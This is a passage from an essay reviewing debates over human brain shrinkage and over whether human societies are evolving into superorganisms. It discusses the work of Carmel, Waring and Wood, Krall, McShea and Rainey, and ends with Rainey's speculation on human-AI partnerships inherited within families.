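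They argued that this date was too recent for smaller bodies, a farming diet or tamer temperaments to explain the shrinkage. They suggested instead that people had begun to store knowledge outside their own heads and make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They offered ants as a model. Traniello, also a co-author of the harvester ant study, had already extended the findings about insects to human evolution, according to WHYY.

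Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the skulls in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and found no reduction over any period since our species appeared. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the period that mattered most to the claim that brains had shrunk. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where farming and cities began at different times.

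Brains can appear to have shrunk when only the mix of populations in the sample has changed. Suppose that brains average 1,450 millilitres in one population and 1,350 in another, and that neither average changes. If 80 percent of the old skulls but only 30 percent of the recent ones come from the first population, the overall average falls from 1,430 to 1,380 millilitres.

DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Human brains have shrunk*. They pointed out that anthropologists had reported smaller brains in recent people long before their study, based on several independent kinds of evidence. They maintained that brains shrank in the Holocene, and encouraged further research into when and why. The date is the weak point in their explanation, because they used it to rule out other causes. If brains began to shrink 10,000 or 20,000 years ago, smaller bodies and changes in diet become possible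 explanations again, and there is much less reason to favor shared knowledge over them.

The evidence from ants doesn't help much either. Larger colonies go with smaller brains in some ants and larger brains in others, and in harvester ants colony size and brain size are unrelated once body size is taken into account. The argument from sterility also fails for humans, because most people can have children. Someone whose intelligence brings them food, allies or a partner can still pass it on, however much their neighbours know.

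People can also become more dependent on one another without any change in their brains. Few city dwellers could track an antelope or light a fire without matches, because they never had to learn. Their children could still learn both, but an ant worker cannot be taught to mate.

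## Are human societies superorganisms, or becoming so?

People in a modern city could hardly feed themselves for a month without the work of strangers. Since the mid-1990s, some researchers have suggested that this dependence is turning human societies into individuals of a higher order. A Royal Society journal devoted an issue to the idea in 2023. Its editors, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, called the idea largely speculative in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), and chose to end the issue with a sceptic.

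### What a group would have to do

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, organisms that used to reproduce independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Natural selection can build such a whole only if groups, like single animals, differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that successful groups leave more groups like themselves. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the honeybee as an example. Bee colonies vary and produce offspring colonies, which resemble the parent colony because they come from a single queen.

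Along the way, conflict inside the group also usually falls, and members lose the ability to live or reproduce alone. These are good signs that selection has been acting on groups, but neither is enough by itself. A prison suppresses conflict among its inmates and stops them from living elsewhere, but prisons don't reproduce, so these features didn't evolve through selection among prisons.

| | Multicellular animal | Ant colony with fixed castes | Human state |
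|---|---|---|---|
| Does it produce new groups of its own kind? | Yes, usually from one fertilised egg | Yes, usually through young queens | Rarely, when it splits or founds a colony |
| Do new groups inherit its differences from others? | Yes, through genes | Yes, through the genes of the queen and her mates | Partly, through laws and language, but states also copy these from each other |
| Does it suppress conflict among its members? | Mostly, though cancers escape control | Mostly, though workers may still compete to lay eggs | Partly, through norms, courts and police |
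| Can a member live alone? | Almost never | Not for long | Physically yes, but few people have the skills |
| Can a member reproduce outside the group? | Only eggs and sperm can | Workers cannot mate, but young queens leave to breed | Yes, people can emigrate and have children elsewhere |

The first two rows matter most, because without them selection between groups has nothing to act on. The case for calling the state a superorganism is strongest in the other three.

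### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to answer the question by measurement. He and Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared the evolution of multicellular organisms with that of insect colonies. In both, the organism or colony grew enormously, its parts specialised, and early on they lost the ability to survive separately. Carmel looked for the same three changes in human societies.

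He measured size by the number of people in a polity (a political unit such as a tribe, city-state or empire) and specialisation by the number of occupations. He judged the third measure, inseparability, by whether a person or small group could leave, survive and have children without contact with any existing society. For each date he considered only the largest polity, and usually recorded a polity when its population first reached a new power of ten.

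| Years ago | Society | People |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | A tribe of several forager bands | Hundreds |
| 10,300 | Jericho | Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 |
| From 5,800 | Uruk, in Mesopotamia | About 40,000 at its peak |
| 5,100 | Egypt, newly united under one king | About 900,000 |
| 2,500 | The Persian Empire | 17 to 35 million |
| 500 | China | More than 100 million |
| In 1982 | China | 1 billion |

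The number of occupations also grew. Foragers had two to four distinct roles, and Carmel found no sign of more in early farming villages. The first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, including potters, weavers and clerks. Egyptian texts from about 3,900 years ago mention more than 60, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and a current US government list has 5,412.

The largest polity therefore grew about ten million times over. Population growth accounts for some of this. The world had roughly 6 to 10 million people when grain farming began and has about 8 billion now, about a thousand times as many. If the largest society had kept the same share of humanity, it would have grown from hundreds of people to hundreds of thousands. The remaining factor of ten thousand reflects people gathering into larger societies.

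The method makes this change look smoother than it was, because record sizes can never go down and Carmel deliberately ignored collapses. For about two thousand years after the Persian Empire, the largest polities stayed between 10 and 100 million people. Carmel takes the short lives of states as a sign that the transition is at an early stage, like a primitive organism whose parts barely hold together. That may be so, but states would also rise and fall if they were not becoming organisms.

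Inseparability is the weakest of his three measures, because he had no data on how often small groups left to found independent societies. He reasons that leaving must have become very hard once cities appeared, since no small group then had all the skills it needed. This is plausible, but it means he infers the third measure from the second. He gives one case of farmers who managed to leave, the Polynesians who settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) between the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

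Even if people could not live outside society at all, they would not be tied to any particular society. Unlike a liver cell, which cannot leave its body for another, a dentist can move from Portugal to Canada. The dentist will depend on other people as much as before, but on different people, and the dentist's children can prosper in Canada even if Portugal does badly.

Carmel offers four predictions to test his hypothesis. As societies become more complex, they should regulate their members more, meet more of those members' basic needs, win a larger share of legal conflicts with individuals, and have population sizes that depend less on climate. Researchers could check these by counting new regulations or government ministries, or by surveying court outcomes. But a rich state with good grain stores would protect its people from drought whether or not it was becoming an organism, so even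 if the predictions came true, they would not distinguish his hypothesis from the simpler one that states have become richer and better organised.

### From genes to culture

Carmel's figures describe what has changed but not why. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, think the cause is a change in how people inherit useful traits. They attribute much of the disagreement about human evolutionary transitions to researchers looking at different evidence. Biologists who look for genetic change tend to find a transition that has stalled. Eörs Szathmáry, who helped to introduce the idea of major transitions, considers human groups too short-lived for a purely biological transition. Anthropologists who look at institutions have already identified several transitions.

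Waring and Wood start from the speed of culture. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint, compare it with genetic evolution using a formula that animal breeders use:

$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}.$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is how much a trait changes per year, $S$ is how far the people who pass the trait on differ from the average, $h^2$ is the share of that difference that their successors inherit, and $G$ is the number of years between receiving the trait and passing it on. Suppose the people who pass on a skill are 10 points better than average. If children inherit 40 percent of the difference through genes and a generation takes 25 years, the skill improves by 0.16 points a year. If people instead learn the skill from one another, keep 10 percent of the difference and pass it on after one year, it improves by 1 point a year, about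 six times faster.

In their preprint, Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. In the first, genes limited how much culture people could have. Stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, which suggests that early humans lacked the mental equipment to improve them. In the second, genes and culture helped each other spread, as dairy farming and the ability of adults to digest milk did. In the third, culture solves a problem before genes can respond. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so the daughters are more likely to need the operation themselves. Each such solution makes people more dependent on the organisations that provide it.

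Waring and Wood believe that humans entered the third stage recently and are still far from completing the transition. ScienceAlert reported that they published a version of the theory in the journal *BioScience* in September 2025. In the University of Maine's announcement, *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks whether a person's genes or the country they live in matters more for how their life turns out. The announcement suggests that if the transition were ever complete, people's descendants might live in societal superorganisms that evolve mainly through cultural change.

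The preprint proposes two numbers for tracking progress. One is the share of the differences between people that culture explains, out of everything that culture and genes explain. If culture accounted for 30 percent of the differences in some trait and genes for 20 percent, the number would be 0.6. The other is the share of the variation in people's survival and reproduction that lies between groups instead of within them:

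$$T_\omega = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}.$$

Suppose people in one country raise two children on average and people in another country of the same size raise four. The variance between the countries is 1. If the variance within each country is 3, then $T_\omega$ is 1/4. It would reach 1 only if everyone in the same country raised the same number of children.

The strongest version of this claim comes from an essay on Prosocial World, which argues that human ancestors already suppressed differences in reproductive success within their groups so thoroughly that they became the primate equivalent of an insect colony. Boehm found that hunter-gatherers did restrain bullies, but restraining a bully doesn't give everyone the same number of children. Waring and Wood accept that reproductive success still varies greatly within societies.

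$T_\omega$ could also be high without competition between cultures. If drought killed many children in one country and few in another, the index would rise even though neither country's customs caused the difference.

The more serious difficulty is that the speed of culture works against the second half of the theory. Culture is fast partly because anyone can learn from anyone. A vaccine invented in one country can protect children in a hundred others within a few years, so the country that invented it keeps little lasting advantage. In ants, a useful new gene stays in the colony where it arose and that colony's descendants, unless it spreads by mating. Waring and Wood reply that conformity and markers of identity such as language keep cultures distinct, and they predict that the boundaries between groups will grow stronger. But Carmel finds that connections have multiplied, and even considers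 whether all of humanity is now one society. A single world society would have no rivals, so selection between societies could not act on it.

### An economy that nobody controls

Most of these accounts treat growing cooperation as at least partly good for those who cooperate. The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall are gloomier. They trace the superorganism to grain farming, which began 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, and they think it pulls people along whether or not it benefits them. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* (Krall, 2023) argues that farmers grow as much grain as they can because harvests are unpredictable and grain keeps. In good years the surplus feeds more children, as well as people who do other jobs, and the larger population then needs more grain. Foragers had no such cycle, since people who frequently move camp cannot store much and have fewer children.

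Krall thinks culture alone does not explain why human farming societies grow, specialise and become mutually dependent, because the colonies of ants and termites that farm fungus show the same pattern. Since these insects have no culture in the human sense, she concludes that farming itself produces the pattern in any species social enough to take it up. She thinks capitalism continues the pattern, because a firm must make a profit and reinvest it to stay in business. She fears that people will be unable to stop climate change and mass extinction, however well they understand them.

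Krall uses "economic superorganism" to mean an interdependent system of production that keeps itself going, though she says humans are not superorganisms in the way that ants are. The best evidence that such a system can spread without benefiting its members comes from early farming. Waring and Wood point out that early farmers' health and nutrition got worse, but well-organised agricultural states still took over most of the world.

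*Ultrasociality without group selection* (Krasnow, 2016), a reply to an earlier paper by Gowdy and Krall, objects that much of the psychology behind human cooperation is older than farming and did not come from group selection. Krall can accept the first point, because she treats an already social species as a precondition for farming. Her claim that people are trapped is harder to defend, because ants cannot discuss whether to stop growing fungus, while governments have closed fisheries and banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A process can also reinforce its own growth without being an organism, as a forest fire does.

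Whether a society serves its members is also a separate question from whether it is an individual. Carmel describes two opposing views of the modern state, that it protects people from hunger and violence and that it takes away their freedom, and thinks both may be true. Similarly, a body feeds and shelters its cells but also kills many of them when they are no longer useful.

### Where the comparison fails

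The 2023 issue ends with a sceptical paper, *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023). McShea, who co-authored the earlier review that judged ant workers to be simpler in complex colonies, compares human societies with complex cells, animals and colonies. He argues that human societies don't appear to be developing in the same way, though he doesn't claim that a human transition is impossible.

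McShea first questions whether a society is a distinct thing. Selection can act on a group only if its members interact more with each other than with outsiders. A cell belongs to one tissue in one organ in one animal, but a person may belong to a family that spans two countries, a profession that spans fifty, a church and a tennis club, and these groups cut across one another. He compares a society to a box of chocolates that have melted and run together. He adds that in colonies of marine animals, division of labour tends not to arise where the individuals are highly connected.

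States are probably better separated than tennis clubs, since they have borders, taxes and armies. McShea admits that his judgement here is impressionistic and that nobody has the data to settle it. To settle it, researchers would have to map who interacts with whom, decide how much each kind of contact counts, and compare the result with a similar map of an animal's cells.

McShea also argues that human societies mostly grow or persist rather than reproduce. When an empire annexes its neighbour, as in Turchin's simulations, the number of societies falls by one and no new society forms. Selection usually works through reproduction, in which many offspring each differ slightly from a successful parent. It can also favour things that grow, as when one aspen clone spreads over a hillside and crowds out another, or things that last longer than their rivals. But selection through growth or persistence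 rarely produces anything as intricate as an eye, because it tests so few versions at a time.

Even if societies reproduced, they would do so slowly. If states lasted 250 years on average, there would have been about 20 generations of them since Egypt became one kingdom. Honeybee colonies that replaced themselves every three years would have had 1,700 generations in the same period, with far more colonies in each generation.

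In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) treats this as the decisive objection. The theory of transitions in individuality explains organisms by selection among groups that reproduce as units, so it doesn't apply to groups that don't reproduce, however large and interdependent they become. Nejad Kourki draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who asks which human groups were supposed to be competing. Forager bands exchanged members so often that they hardly differed, and the larger populations that shared a language didn't act together. Settled villages fit better, but goods and ideas moved between them.

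Supporters of cultural group selection can answer that groups don't need to reproduce, because a successful group's customs also spread when other groups imitate them. This is a good reason to think that selection among customs is real and fast. But it doesn't make the groups into individuals, because only the customs reproduce, as when one country copies another's legal code.

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod develop this thought by treating the customs themselves as the individuals. Hunting large animals, for example, depends on traditions for making tools, finding prey and cutting up meat, which are of little use without one another. They argue that such a bundle of traditions went through the steps of a transition. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions can't be individuals because they are features of people and groups, as coat colour is a feature of a horse. Claes Andersson and Tamás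 Czárán instead propose that the individual is the "sociont", a closed community of early humans together with its way of life. Their proposal also faces Sterelny's problem, because they don't make clear how large such a community was.

### Do societies need a breeding caste?

No human society has anything like a breeding queen. McShea uses a model by Carl Simpson to explain why that matters. Suppose 1 percent of a colony's members carry a harmful mutation. If 100 members chosen at random found a new colony, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them carries it. If a single breeder founds the colony, the chance is 1 percent. Having few breeders therefore makes a new colony less likely to start with harmful mutations, and once a colony has dedicated breeders, its other members are free to specialise. Colonies of bryozoans, tiny animals that live mostly in the sea, have dedicated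 breeders and a division of labour, while coral colonies have no dedicated breeders and almost no division of labour.

Women bear the children in every human society, but they are not a breeding caste. They can do most other work as well, and almost any group of men and women could found a new society. Human specialisation is also mostly reversible. An accountant can retrain as a gardener, whereas a soldier ant keeps her large jaws for life. McShea argues only that flexible specialists don't fit the pattern of earlier transitions, and accepts that they may be better than permanent ones.

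In Carmel's comparison, animals and insect colonies split into breeders and helpers first, in groups of hundreds, and developed other specialisations in much larger groups. Human societies develop trades once they have more than a few thousand people, but have not developed a breeding caste even with billions. Carmel explains this with an argument from the biologist Eva Jablonka. Genes can change a group only if some members die or have fewer offspring than others, but culture can change it without anyone dying, because people can alter their behaviour. On this view, a cultural transition never needed a breeding caste.

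This explains how societies can become complex without one, but not what would align people's interests in its place. A worker ant who cannot mate gains almost nothing by letting her colony fail, while an official can enrich a family by robbing the state. Laws and norms limit the damage, but enforcing them takes continual effort and money.

*Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* suggests that insect colonies are the wrong comparison for human societies. Specialists in a human economy are mostly unrelated, and they depend on each other because each does something the others cannot. The nearest parallel may be the first complex cells, which arose when one simple cell came to live inside another of a different kind. The two cells were unrelated, and neither became the other's sterile helper. This is a strong reply to sceptics who look only for queens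 and workers. But the two cells became one individual because they came to reproduce together, each dividing when the other did, whereas a baker and a plumber who need each other's services have children independently.

McShea's last reason concerns the loss of parts in a group's members, which he calls a "complexity drain". Cells in animals have fewer kinds of internal parts than single-celled creatures that must feed, move and defend themselves, and some ant workers have lost their ovaries. People have not lost parts on anything like that scale, and the evidence that their brains have shrunk is disputed. A person who had learned the skills could still survive alone in the wild, but as far as anyone knows, no human cell could.

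### A major transition without a new individual

John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list of major transitions included two kinds of change. Some transitions produced new individuals, and others, such as the origin of language, produced new ways of passing on information. Nejad Kourki thinks human history may well include the second kind. The objections about queens and offspring don't count against this, and the first half of Waring and Wood's theory, the shift from genes to culture, could be right even if the second half is wrong.

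Large societies would still need explaining. Nejad Kourki suggests studying how the interests of people and groups come to coincide, since a state may gain by growing even if it never reproduces. Neighbouring peoples may also deliberately reject each other's customs, which would keep groups distinct without selection between them.

Nejad Kourki also worries about Carmel's prediction that societies will control their members more as they become more complex. If people believe that losing their freedom is a law of nature, they may stop resisting it, and rulers may use the belief as an excuse. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were large and complex without strict control from the top. If they are right, societies can avoid greater control as they become more complex. The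 worry doesn't make the prediction false, but it is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting it.

### Making a unit of selection on purpose

Outside intervention can make things reproduce as a group even if they don't do so on their own. Rainey describes an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in colour, one glowing green and the other red. Sixty small communities began with equal numbers of each, which made them look yellow. Every two days the researchers picked 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest, yellow communities persisted. Selection between communities had overcome the advantage of green cells within them, although the bacteria had not organised themselves.

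An authority could in principle do the same with people, but it would have to assign everyone to a group, forbid marriage and migration between groups, and replace failed groups by splitting successful ones in two. Rainey thinks the groups would stop behaving as units as soon as enforcement ended, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. Only a human equivalent of the queen bee could make the arrangement last. He considers that infinitely unlikely and says it would be horrific for people as they are now.

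A partnership between a person and an artificial intelligence seems to Rainey much easier to bring about, and closer to the origin of the complex cell. It would need three conditions. The AI devices must differ, as they would if each learned from its own user. They must affect how long users live or how many children users have, for example through advice on health or the choice of a partner. And parents must pass a copy of their device's algorithms to their children, by custom or by law. Families with helpful devices would then leave more descendants with similar devices, and selection would act on person and device together. Rainey expects each to grow more dependent on the other, until nobody needed to enforce the copying. A family can also hand down a useful tool such as a hammer, but unlike the AI device, a hammer doesn't learn from its owner or respond.

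The inheritance condition is the hard one to meet. Rainey notes that some parents already hand down phones with their apps, but companies also update the same AI system for millions of users at once. As long as that continues, a child's AI will resemble a stranger's about as much as a parent's. Software also changes within months, while human generations take decades, so a helpful device might be obsolete before it could affect how many grandchildren its owner had. A law could require families to keep and copy their own versions, which is the possibility that worries Rainey most. A government or religious movement that controlled the copying could alter the algorithms for its own ends, and parents would pass the changes on to their children.
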